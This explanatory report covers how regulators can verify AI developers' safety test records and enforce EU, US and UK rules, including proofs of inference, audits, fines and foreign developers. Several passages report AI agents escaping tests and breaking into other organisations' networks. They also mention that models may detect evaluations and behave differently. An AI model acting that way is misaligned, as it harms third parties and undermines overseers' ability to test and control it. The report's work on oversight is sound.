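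Arithmetic is a bigger obstacle than cost. Models normally use floating-point numbers, and the rounding varies slightly with the hardware and with how the host groups requests. A proof needs exact results, so both new systems prove the output of a modified model that uses whole numbers. Solberg found that Sable's version agreed with the original on the most likely next token 86.3 per cent of the time. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top choices of FlashProve's version at every token. A developer would therefore have to serve the whole-number model to its customers for the proofs to apply to the model they use.

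The proofs can also cover less than they appear to. Solberg, who built the competing system, points out that FlashProve by default checks only one token of a reply, and that a truncated reply would pass as a shorter one. An optional setting checks every token, but less strictly. Anthropic warns that the published paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code may not match exactly. Ticong adds that nobody maintains the software and that Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services.

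Faster methods give up some certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation and reveals only those along a path through the model. Making the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The method assumes that a different model would produce recognisably different values. This assumption is based on experiments, so it may fail for untested models.

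The start-up Attestable claims to prove 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model. Xia and colleagues describe the source of this claim as an unreviewed company blog post, and in August noze found no public software that outsiders could use to repeat the benchmarks. All these systems are still at the research stage, and regulators should not make inspections depend on them yet.

### Checks that need no new technology

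The methods above can confirm that the inspector has the right model, but her test may still mislead her if the model detects it and behaves differently. The best check is to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, which is how Volkswagen's emissions cheating was exposed. She can replay real requests from the usage logs, with names removed, and look for differences between the replies customers got and the model's behaviour in formal tests. This works for common behaviour, but her sample may miss a dangerous act that occurs once in a million conversations.

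Surprise sampling makes it harder for a developer to prepare a clean set of files. The inspector picks test numbers at random from the sealed log and asks for the complete files the same day. She can also use the product through ordinary customer accounts for a month, keep copies of the replies, and then ask the developer for its records of those conversations. If an entry is missing or names a different model version, she has found a fault without relying on anything the developer supplied.

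Inspectors can use customers' records in the same way, and government departments that use the model can supply theirs easily. If a developer's log omitted 1 per cent of conversations, comparing it with 300 randomly chosen customer records would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing a gap. Victims of an incident may also hold matching evidence. In a case like the Medicare breach, investigators could compare the times in the server's log with those in the agent's transcript.

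Cloud bills can reveal tests that are missing from the file. Fifty runs of 200,000 tokens should use about 10 million tokens, so a meter reading of 12 million would suggest ten more runs. This works only if the developer meters its tests separately, because 2 million tokens would be too few to notice in the total for a public service that handles a trillion a day. A developer with its own data centre has no outside bill, so inspectors would have to rely on its internal meters or on physical measurements. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on verifying AI development, lists analog sensors among the methods that researchers are exploring.

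An inspector should get the developer's cloud bill from the cloud company, not from the developer. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its supposed cash probably didn't exist. For years, its auditor had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of checking with the bank.

An inspector might interview two engineers separately and ask how many times they ran the network test, what they threw away, and who chose the threshold. Honest people forget details, so a discrepancy is a reason to check the logs, not proof of deceit.

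Whistleblowers may be the only source for something that never entered the records, such as an instruction not to write up a test. California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The EU's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. Employees may still fear the consequences of speaking out. Until May 2024, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. A tip may also be partial or mistaken, and in a small team it may be obvious who sent it. Officials should use tips to decide which records to seize or sample, so that the case doesn't depend on one person's word.

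### What a regulator can use now

| Method | What it can establish | Main cost | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed logs with outside deposit | An entry has not changed since sealing | Very low | Ready |
| Surprise samples, outside records, interviews and whistleblowers | Records are missing or false | Staff time | Ready |
| Output comparison | Two models probably are, or are not, the same | Tens to thousands of queries | Ready if the regulator has a trusted copy |
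| Hardware attestation | Which model and software an enclave loaded | About 48 times ordinary use in one prototype, perhaps 5 with graphics chips | Ready for small trials, unproven for frontier models |
| Cryptographic proof | A committed model produced a given reply | 41 to 94 times the original computing | Research |

Lawmakers can require developers to deposit hashes before the research is finished. A developer could deposit the hashes of each model version and of its instructions and filters on the day of release, and the top hash of its logs every hour. It should also record the seed of each reply where its software allows, so that an inspector can rerun the request. These steps would cost very little, and a hash deposited after an incident can't show what a file contained before the incident.

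## How are the duties enforced?

If an inspector finds that ten transcripts are missing, someone must have the power to demand them and to penalise the developer if it can't produce them. The European Commission can do both, while in California and New York the attorney general has to sue to obtain a penalty.

### From a request to a fine

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It normally starts with a written request for information, under rules set out in its *Article 91*. The request sets a deadline and may cover the documentation that the AI Act requires a developer to write, and anything else the Commission needs to judge compliance. If the answers aren't enough, the Commission can evaluate the model using the access powers described earlier.

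Suppose the evaluation shows that the model in the hypothetical network test breaks into the network far more often than the developer reported. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to correct its documentation, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can instead offer commitments, such as repeating the test with better tools before each release, and the Commission can make them binding.

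If the danger is urgent, the European Commission doesn't have to wait for this process to finish. The procedural regulation it adopted in July 2026 lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It must have prima facie evidence, meaning evidence that looks sufficient at first sight, that the developer has broken the act, and it must show a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects.

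Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply can't exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives after the deadline. Three weeks is probably enough for a company with an orderly test file, but one that first has to work out which tests it ran would struggle.

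The developer can't see the Commission's file until it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with other people's business secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the rest of the file without redactions, and they may not share it with the developer. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold some documents even from them. Neither they nor the developer can see the Commission's internal papers.

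These limits protect a cloud company or competitor that has supplied evidence, but they also make it harder for the developer to defend itself. The engineer who ran the network test may be best able to spot a mistake in an expert's analysis, but she might see only a redacted version.

The Commission then imposes a fine or closes the case. It can reopen a closed case if the developer gave it misleading information or broke a binding commitment, or if the systemic risks of the developer's model have changed significantly. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

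The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step in the investigation, including a request for information, restarts the five years. The total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time spent in court. If a breach ended in June 2027 and the Commission requested information in June 2031, it could impose a fine until June 2036.

A developer that follows the EU's voluntary Code of Practice can discard records of serious incidents after five years. The Commission could still have the power to punish a breach after the developer has lawfully deleted the records that would prove it.

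### What a "simple" request requires

The Commission's first letters to developers were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. A developer's lawyer might reasonably wonder whether the company had to answer, because the phrase has a special meaning elsewhere in the AI Act.

That meaning comes from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, which reproduces an article added by the 2026 Omnibus. The article covers certain AI systems, as distinct from the models inside them, including products such as chatbots when the same company or group built both the model and the product. The AI Office can ask for information about these systems by formal decision or by "simple request". In a simple request, it must tell the company that it doesn't have to reply, but that any reply must be correct and not misleading. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames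 and limits powers* shows that the EU's member states wanted this exemption during the Omnibus negotiations.

Article 91, which governs requests about models, has no such exemption. The developer or its representative "shall supply the information requested". The European Commission's *Article 101*, which reproduces the text as amended to 27 July 2026, allows a fine for failing to comply with an Article 91 request or for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer. A general-purpose model developer therefore has to answer an Article 91 request, whatever the Commission calls it.

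Article 101 plainly allows fines both for bad answers and for not answering. A developer that stayed silent could object that Article 91 requires the letter to warn only about fines for bad answers, but that argument is weak. Still, the Commission is unlikely to fine anyone for ignoring one letter. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission can follow an unanswered request with another, and that a company that ignores the later one risks a fine.

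A company such as OpenAI could receive both kinds of letter, one about a model and one about a chatbot that uses it. It would have to answer the letter about the model but could decline a simple request about the chatbot. Both letters must state their legal basis, so the company's lawyers should check that first.

### The requests of August 2026

Mätzler dates the Commission's first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' commentary, dates them to 29 August. The later date can't be right, because Euractiv reported the requests on 26 August. Mätzler was also well placed to know, because his firm represents developers before the AI Office.

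The requests went to two groups, one of which was developers of some of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these developers prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release. She said the Commission had not written to every developer because it had already been in close contact with some.

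The other group, more than 30 companies, received questions about copyright and training data. They had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia.

The Commission did not initially name any recipients. In October, it contacted OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. On 6 November, it sent both companies further questions, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies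 had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had answered the August requests and had reported incidents as the AI Act requires. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. She said the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. A fine for failing to report can't fix that, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Fixing it would take a duty to monitor the agents, or at least to search their transcripts regularly.

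By early December, the Commission had received replies to its requests but had announced no penalty and opened no formal proceedings. News reports in October had described it as already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, which was true only in a broad sense. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

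More than three months had passed since the first letters. That is slow compared with how often developers release new models, though not unusually slow for a legal investigation. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra within two weeks of the August requests.

### How much would a developer pay?

The EU's maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it applies only to a developer that broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the developer made under the Code of Practice.

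California's SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. From January 2027, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

For an invented developer with $20 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum comes to $600 million:

0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million

A $1 million penalty would be 0.005 per cent of turnover. California would have to prove 600 separate violations and win the maximum penalty for each to match the EU's limit.

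A rough calculation shows how much this difference could matter. Suppose the developer can earn an extra $50 million by hiding a bad test result and releasing its model early. A penalty deters a developer that cares only about money if

probability of punishment × penalty > gain

The developer would gain from breaking the rules even if it was certain to pay a $1 million penalty, but a $600 million fine would deter it if the chance of having to pay was above 8.3 per cent.

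The difference in practice is smaller than the gap between these figures, because both are maximums and the EU has not yet fined anyone under these rules. A company found to have lied about a dangerous model could also lose customers and investors, whatever the penalty. Even so, $1 million is little more than OpenAI was spending every two days to search its old agent runs, so a developer could treat a fine of that size as an ordinary business expense.

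The size of a single fine also matters less if the developer must pay again for each day it refuses to cooperate. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Omnibus lets the AI Office impose these periodic penalty payments when it supervises AI systems. They suit cases where a company refuses to produce documents, because the company can stop the payments at any time by handing the documents over.

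### Orders to withdraw a model or keep documents

A fine comes after the harm, so it is the wrong tool for a model that is still breaking into people's networks. An order to withdraw the model can prevent further damage. Withdrawal may also cost the developer more than a fine. If the hypothetical developer earned a fifth of its $20 billion annual revenue in the EU, losing two months of those sales would cost it about $667 million, more than the maximum fine.

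But a withdrawal order also hurts hospitals, schools and businesses that have built software on the model. Officials may hesitate to issue one for a record-keeping offence, and a developer with many customers would know that. A more credible order would restrict one risky tool or block a new release until the developer handed over the missing records. Withdrawal also does little about models the developer uses only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

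An order to preserve documents is much less disruptive, and officials can issue it before they know whether anyone has broken the law. In January 2026, the Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents and data relating to the chatbot Grok until the end of the year. Grok had been producing sexualised images of real people, including children. The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and extended an earlier order that covered X's recommendation algorithms. It opened a formal investigation into Grok later that month.

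The order made it unlawful for X to delete documents while the Commission decided what to ask for, but it did not give officials any documents. Such an order would matter most to a regulator investigating a developer that deletes its logs on a short schedule. Without one, a company that kept logs for only 30 days would have deleted everything from before 7 October by the time the Commission sent its detailed questions about the summer's incidents on 6 November.

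Article 75a of the AI Act allows the AI Office to make a company keep all the data and documents needed to judge whether an AI system complies. The articles on requests, evaluations and fines for general-purpose models contain no equivalent power. The Commission might be able to order preservation as an interim measure, but it would need to show urgency and evidence of a breach, and it may not have that evidence at the start of an investigation.

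A request for information offers some protection against deletion, because a developer that deleted the requested files would be failing to comply. But it covers only the files that officials asked for. A legislature could close this gap by requiring developers to stop deleting all related records as soon as they receive a request or discover a serious incident. American courts already expect something similar of companies that can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, and can penalise them for destroying relevant evidence. The new rule would need an end date and an exception for unrelated customer conversations, or it would repeat the privacy problems of the New York order against OpenAI.

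### Who does the checking?

The AI Office had about 140 employees before its enforcement powers took effect, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Those 40 could read the developers' written answers but not the 50 petabytes of data that OpenAI was searching for misbehaving agents, so they have to rely on samples, software and outside help.

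Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for strict enforcement, considers the office's planned staff and budget inadequate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. That number is a judgement, but the comparison with developers' resources supports the view that the office needs more. In an open letter that Uuk describes, Pour Demain and other groups note that the act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including how much computing a developer used and its test results.

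The office can get some help without hiring more staff. Businesses that build products on a general-purpose model can complain about its developer, and the office has opened a reporting channel for them. Outside experts can supply technical skills, subject to the independence rules discussed earlier. When the office finds that an AI system breaks the rules, Article 75a lets it recover the full cost of its supervision from the company.

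Private auditors could do far more of the work, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace one that finds too much. Illinois will face this problem when its audits begin in 2028. Even if a developer never asks for a favourable report, an auditor who wants next year's contract could decide that ten runs were all discarded because of technical faults.

The best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year pollution control experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories there normally hired and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central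 fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors and how much from checking their work. It is also easier to measure smoke again than to repeat a test of an AI agent. But the experiment is strong evidence that auditors' honesty depends on who hires them and whether anyone checks their work.

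Two California bills introduced in 2025 approached this problem differently. An early version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some injury lawsuits. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient body, so the state would have had to watch the certifiers closely. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Enrolment would let the state exclude a dishonest auditor, but developers could still choose among the rest.

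Recommendations made in California in November 2026 would go further by having the state license auditors and assign them to developers, but these proposals impose no duties yet. Assigning auditors would remove the main conflict of interest if the state also controlled the fee and chose the next year's auditor. A developer could pay into a common fund without knowing which auditor would get its money.

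The hardest part would be finding enough auditors. If California licensed five firms and three already sold other services to a developer, the state would have only two to choose from, and the developer could learn in advance how both worked. The state might also assign a weak firm that missed problems a better one would have found. Licensing should therefore include a practical test, such as grading transcripts for which officials already know the right answers.

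The state could also repeat part of each audit, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Without rerunning the model, an official could regrade twenty transcripts chosen at random and compare her results with the auditor's. If the auditor had misgraded one transcript in ten, the official would have an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one mistake. This would suit a small agency better than inspecting every developer itself, but it works only if the law requires developers to keep the transcripts.

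### What can the United States do without a federal law?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary, so the government can't use it to fine a company that dismisses its auditor or throws away its test files.

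The accord could still have a practical effect. A board committee may ask questions that executives would rather avoid, and investors can notice when an auditor leaves. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against businesses that deceive consumers, including through public statements about a pledge. A developer that falsely told customers an independent auditor had approved its safeguards might therefore break the law, even though it had no duty to hire one. A vague promise to behave responsibly would be much harder to enforce.

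An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents without a special law on AI records, which makes its inquiry more forceful than the accord.

In a civil case, such as California's suit against OpenAI, each side can also demand relevant documents from the other before trial. That may give a state access to internal files that SB 53 doesn't expressly let it inspect. But a lawsuit covers only the matters in dispute and may take years, so it can't replace a routine inspection that might find a faulty safeguard before anyone gets hurt.

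### Developers' objections

Developers may argue that the EU has no authority over the summer's incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches, with some saying it covers models on the market but not those still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official's reply that the rules don't apply during the test phase. The official said they do apply if a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

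That reply has a weakness, because most of the duties apply only when a developer places a model on the market. An agent that breaks into a company in the EU affects the market, but its developer hasn't necessarily placed the model on it. The Commission could instead argue that the incidents exposed broader faults in how the companies assess risk. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the act's exemptions for research. If the Commission opens proceedings, the courts may have to settle this.

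Critics also object that the Commission investigates the case, makes the accusation and decides the fine. An American state attorney general, by contrast, has to convince a judge before a company owes anything. The developer can answer the preliminary findings before the Commission decides, and the Court of Justice can review the fine in full. These are real safeguards, but they come late. A developer could lose months of sales under an interim measure before it saw the Commission's file. The Commission should therefore keep such measures short and explain the evidence for them in detail.

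President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The August requests are poor evidence for that, since they also went to companies in Europe and Asia. The later questions about safety incidents went only to two American developers. The obvious reason is that both had disclosed serious incidents, but Virkkunen told ECO that other companies had also had incidents. The Commission could answer the accusation better by sending those companies the same questions.

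Developers can also object that a company faces the same 3 per cent limit on fines for an incomplete answer as for breaking the AI Act's safety rules, which is plainly more serious. The EU seems to accept this distinction for AI systems. According to Mondaq, the limit there for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information is 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million.

The Commission must make any fine proportionate, so it should never fine a company $600 million for a missing appendix. Keeping the higher limit also makes sense because a lower one could reward developers for withholding records. Suppose the invented developer knows that its records would prove a breach deserving the full 3 per cent. If the fine for withholding them were capped at 1 per cent, or $200 million, it might save $400 million by refusing to hand them over.

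## What can a regulator do when the developer is abroad?

Even a $600 million fine won't deter a developer if the regulator can't collect it. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has this problem with the Online Safety Act, which requires websites to assess and reduce certain risks to people in the UK. Ofcom's online safety director wrote to a parliamentary committee that, by 6 October, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 companies, worth over £7 million (Griffiths, 2026). Two companies had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2 per cent of the amount owed. Most of the smaller services that Ofcom has pursued are based overseas.

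### Applying a law, deciding a case and enforcing the result

A government needs three separate powers to regulate a foreign developer. It must be able to make its law apply to the company, decide a case against it, and make it obey the decision.

AI laws usually claim jurisdiction over foreign developers based on sales or effects in the country. The EU's AI Act covers models on the EU market, as well as AI systems run from elsewhere if people use their output in the EU. Courts have accepted similar claims over other internet companies. In February 2026, the Court of Appeal for British Columbia held that the province's privacy law applied to Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company. Borden Ladner Gervais' *Beyond BC* (2026) explains that collecting residents' personal information was likely to create a "real and substantial connection" with the province, even if the company had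 stopped doing business there. A law based on effects could also cover a developer whose agent broke into a local server, as in the Medicare breach, even if nobody in the country had bought the model.

Before deciding a case, a regulator must notify the company properly and let it respond. If the company stays silent, the regulator can usually decide anyway. The American web forum 4chan argued that Ofcom's notices had no legal effect in the United States because Ofcom had emailed them instead of using a legal assistance treaty, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom, Your Case Is Legally Void* (2026). A local representative who can accept notices would largely prevent that dispute.

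Enforcement is much harder when the developer is abroad, because a government can normally use force only on its own territory. If a company has assets in the UK, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs to seize them. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* says that if the company has no UK assets, recovering the fine can depend on whether a foreign court will recognise the British judgment.

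American courts may well refuse to enforce a foreign regulator's penalties. 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington, and Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed their case on 15 September 2026. Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026) reports that he found Ofcom immune as part of the British government. But he added that Ofcom would probably have to enforce any judgment in the United States, where the forums could defend themselves. He also noted that American courts generally decline to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution and don't necessarily have to enforce foreign penalties.

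Byrne (2026), who is 4chan's lawyer, treats these remarks as settling the matter in practice in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*. The remarks weren't needed for the ruling, so they don't bind other judges. Still, the one about penalties should worry AI regulators. A developer might struggle to argue that free speech protects it from handing over a hacking test, but a fine is a penalty whether it concerns speech or AI testing.

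### Clearview AI, 4chan and DeepSeek

Regulators have already tried to enforce digital laws against foreign companies, with very different results.

| Case | Sanction | Information produced | Money paid | Service changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands | €95.7 million in fines and penalties | Partial answers in France | No known payment | No public evidence that it deleted the data |
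| Clearview AI in the UK | £7.5 million fine and a deletion order, under appeal | Some figures about its clients, in its own appeal | No known payment | Deletion order still in dispute |
| 4chan in the UK | £540,000 in fines, plus daily penalties | None | None | No |
| DeepSeek in Italy | Privacy order; separate consumer case | A reply denying that EU law applied; later, proposals to the consumer regulator | No fine | App withdrawn from stores; new warnings promised |
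| DeepSeek in South Korea | Pause in downloads; recommendations | Yes | No fine | Yes |

Clearview AI sells police a search engine that matches a face against photographs from the public web. The company has said its database holds more than 30 billion images. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had ignored an order. The Netherlands fined it another €30.5 million in 2024. The French regulator found that Clearview had answered only part of the questionnaire it was sent. The company had no office in the EU, so officials had little to seize.

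In Britain, Clearview AI is still disputing whether the law applies to it. The privacy regulator fined the company in 2022, a tribunal ruled in 2023 that British data law didn't cover it, and a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in 2025. The Court of Appeal scheduled its hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). No judgment had appeared by early December. Clearview argues that the law covers only businesses that monitor people's behaviour themselves, which it says it doesn't do (Biometric Update, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). An AI developer could similarly argue that its customers, not the developer, caused the effects in the regulator's country.

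Ofcom's dispute with 4chan began in April 2025, when the regulator demanded the written assessment of illegal content that the Online Safety Act required 4chan to prepare. 4chan didn't supply it, and in October Ofcom fined it £20,000. In March 2026, Ofcom fined it another £520,000, mostly for having no age checks (Ofcom, *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography*). When Ofcom renewed its demand for that money in July, 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster (Scottish Legal News, *And finally… spin your wheels*).

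On 28 January 2025, Italy's privacy regulator gave DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, 20 days to explain how it used Italians' data. Within two days, DeepSeek answered that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The regulator called this wholly inadequate and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Telegraf.news' *Китайский чат-бот DeepSeek заблокировали в Италии* reports the block on the app but wrongly states that the regulator didn't wait for an answer. Newsmax's *Governments Turn the Heat Up on DeepSeek*, a January 2026 list of government actions, does not mention any end to the block.

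Yet in December 2025, DeepSeek settled a case with Italy's competition authority by making binding promises about its Italian service. Mondaq's *Transparency Of Information And Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that DeepSeek agreed to display a permanent warning in Italian that answers may be inaccurate. The authority's demand was easy to meet, whereas complying with the privacy order would have meant accepting that European data law governed the whole business.

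South Korea's privacy regulator got more from DeepSeek, which admitted in February 2025 that it had overlooked some Korean privacy rules and suspended new downloads. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a firm linked to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. DeepSeek stopped sending them, revised its privacy policy and reopened downloads in late April. Existing users kept their access throughout the suspension.

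None of these cases produced a safety test file, but they suggest that a foreign company cooperates when it wants to stay in the market and can meet the regulator's demands. Large companies with British businesses behave quite differently from 4chan. Meta, WhatsApp, X and TikTok challenged Ofcom's information notices in a British court, and lost on 30 October 2026. According to The Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026), the court wanted evidence of the extra burden each notice created, and did not accept a company's size as proof. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are more like Meta than 4chan because they sell to businesses across Europe.

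Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, also said that nine of the 11 companies it fined had either introduced the required protections or left the UK, according to LBC's *Ofcom ‘chasing down’ unpaid social media fines*. A website that leaves no longer exposes British children to its content, so Ofcom can fairly count its departure as a success. But an AI regulator that wants records may lose its best chance of getting them when a developer leaves, and the developer's AI agents could still break into computers in the country.

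### Putting pressure on a foreign developer

A regulator that can't reach a developer may still be able to threaten the developer's sales, or act against people and companies the developer depends on. The methods below are ordered roughly from mildest to harshest.

**Conditions on sale.** Before a developer enters the market, the regulator can make it agree to answer requests and accept the authority of local courts. The regulator could also require a bond, which is money held in the country. If the developer refused to comply, officials could draw on the bond without needing an American judge.

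The size of the market limits what a regulator can demand. Suppose the invented developer with $20 billion in turnover earns 0.5 per cent of it, or $100 million a year, in one country. A fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover would be $600 million, or six years of local sales, so the developer might leave instead of paying. If the EU provides a fifth of its revenue, it would lose $4 billion a year by leaving, far more than the fine. A small country should therefore avoid fines so large that the developer would clearly do better to leave.

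Governments can refuse to buy from a developer that withholds records. In October 2026, the United States ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to Blasting News' *USA blocca DeepSeek AI per sicurezza nazionale* (2026). Australia, Taiwan and the Czech Republic had imposed similar bans in 2025. The bans may protect official data, but they don't oblige DeepSeek to produce records. A contract with an inspection clause would be more useful for getting records, because American courts enforce ordinary contract debts more readily than foreign fines, but it works only if the developer wants the contract.

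**Local customers.** Regulators can also act against businesses and public bodies that use the product. In 2021, Sweden's privacy regulator fined the country's police authority 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had used Clearview. A financial supervisor could similarly forbid banks to use a model until its developer produces the test file. The banks would then have reason to press the developer for it, but they would be at a disadvantage if foreign competitors could keep using the model.

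**App stores and cloud hosts.** Apple and Google have large businesses in most countries, so a regulator can reach them when it can't reach an app's developer. In June 2025, a German data protection commissioner asked both companies to remove DeepSeek from their stores. Removing an app stops new installations but leaves the website and existing copies working. It also does little to stop businesses from using the model through an API. Officials could restrict that access by ordering a local cloud company to stop reselling the model, or payment firms to stop handling the developer's fees. If the developer runs its own servers abroad, there may be no local host to order.

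In serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. The breach must be continuing, so an unpaid fine is not enough. Griffiths has suggested that Parliament remove that requirement and make urgent orders easier to get. Byrne objects that people can evade a block with a virtual private network, which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. A determined individual can do this, but a hospital is unlikely to build its software on a service that a court has blocked. Like a withdrawal order, though, a block would hurt existing customers, so it would seldom be a suitable response to a missing record.

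A regulator can threaten to hold a foreign company's directors personally liable. Ignoring an information notice is a crime under the Online Safety Act, and Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager who may share the liability. The Dutch privacy regulator said in 2024 that it would look into holding Clearview's directors personally responsible. Such threats matter most when executives travel. In August 2024, French police arrested Pavel Durov, a French citizen who heads the messaging service Telegram, in an investigation that included Telegram's refusal to give information to the authorities. A month later, Telegram announced that it would disclose suspects' phone numbers and internet addresses in response to valid legal requests.

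The timing suggests that the arrest made a difference. Arresting a visiting executive over a missing test file would be far harder to defend, and other governments might do the same to citizens of the regulator's country. If the executive stayed at home, extradition would normally require the conduct to be a crime in both countries.

### The limits set by downloadable weights

All these methods interrupt something the developer or its partners must keep doing, such as selling subscriptions or answering requests. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run copies without the developer's help.

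DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. Microsoft began offering R1 on its Azure cloud service on 29 January, the day before Italy's privacy order. This hardly mattered for the order's purpose, because a copy on Microsoft's servers doesn't send Italians' data to DeepSeek in China. But if Italy had acted because R1 could break into computer networks, blocking the app would have achieved very little, because the model was available elsewhere.

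| Method | Why it is weak against downloadable weights |
|---|---|
| Conditions on sale | The developer may sell nothing in the country |
| Public procurement | The developer may earn nothing when an agency runs its own copy, so it loses nothing from a ban |
| Local customers | A business can run a copy without telling the developer or the regulator |
| App stores and cloud hosts | Other sites can repost the file, and users can run it on their own machines |
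| Blocking | A copy needs no connection once someone has downloaded it |
| Directors' liability | A director can't recall copies that other people hold |

A regulator can still download the published model and test it without asking anyone. But it would not have the developer's test records, unreleased versions or reasons for publishing.

Hardware also limits who can use the largest models. Most people would have to rent access from a cloud company, and a regulator may have authority over that company. This helps less with models that are small or compressed enough to run on an office computer. The threat of losing future sales may still persuade a developer to produce records after a release, but the release can't be undone. Regulators should therefore ask for the test file before the developer publishes the weights.

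### When the developer's own government objects

A developer may want to cooperate but face punishment at home for doing so. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. In serious cases, a company can be fined up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and ordered to suspend its business. China's privacy law has a similar rule for personal information.

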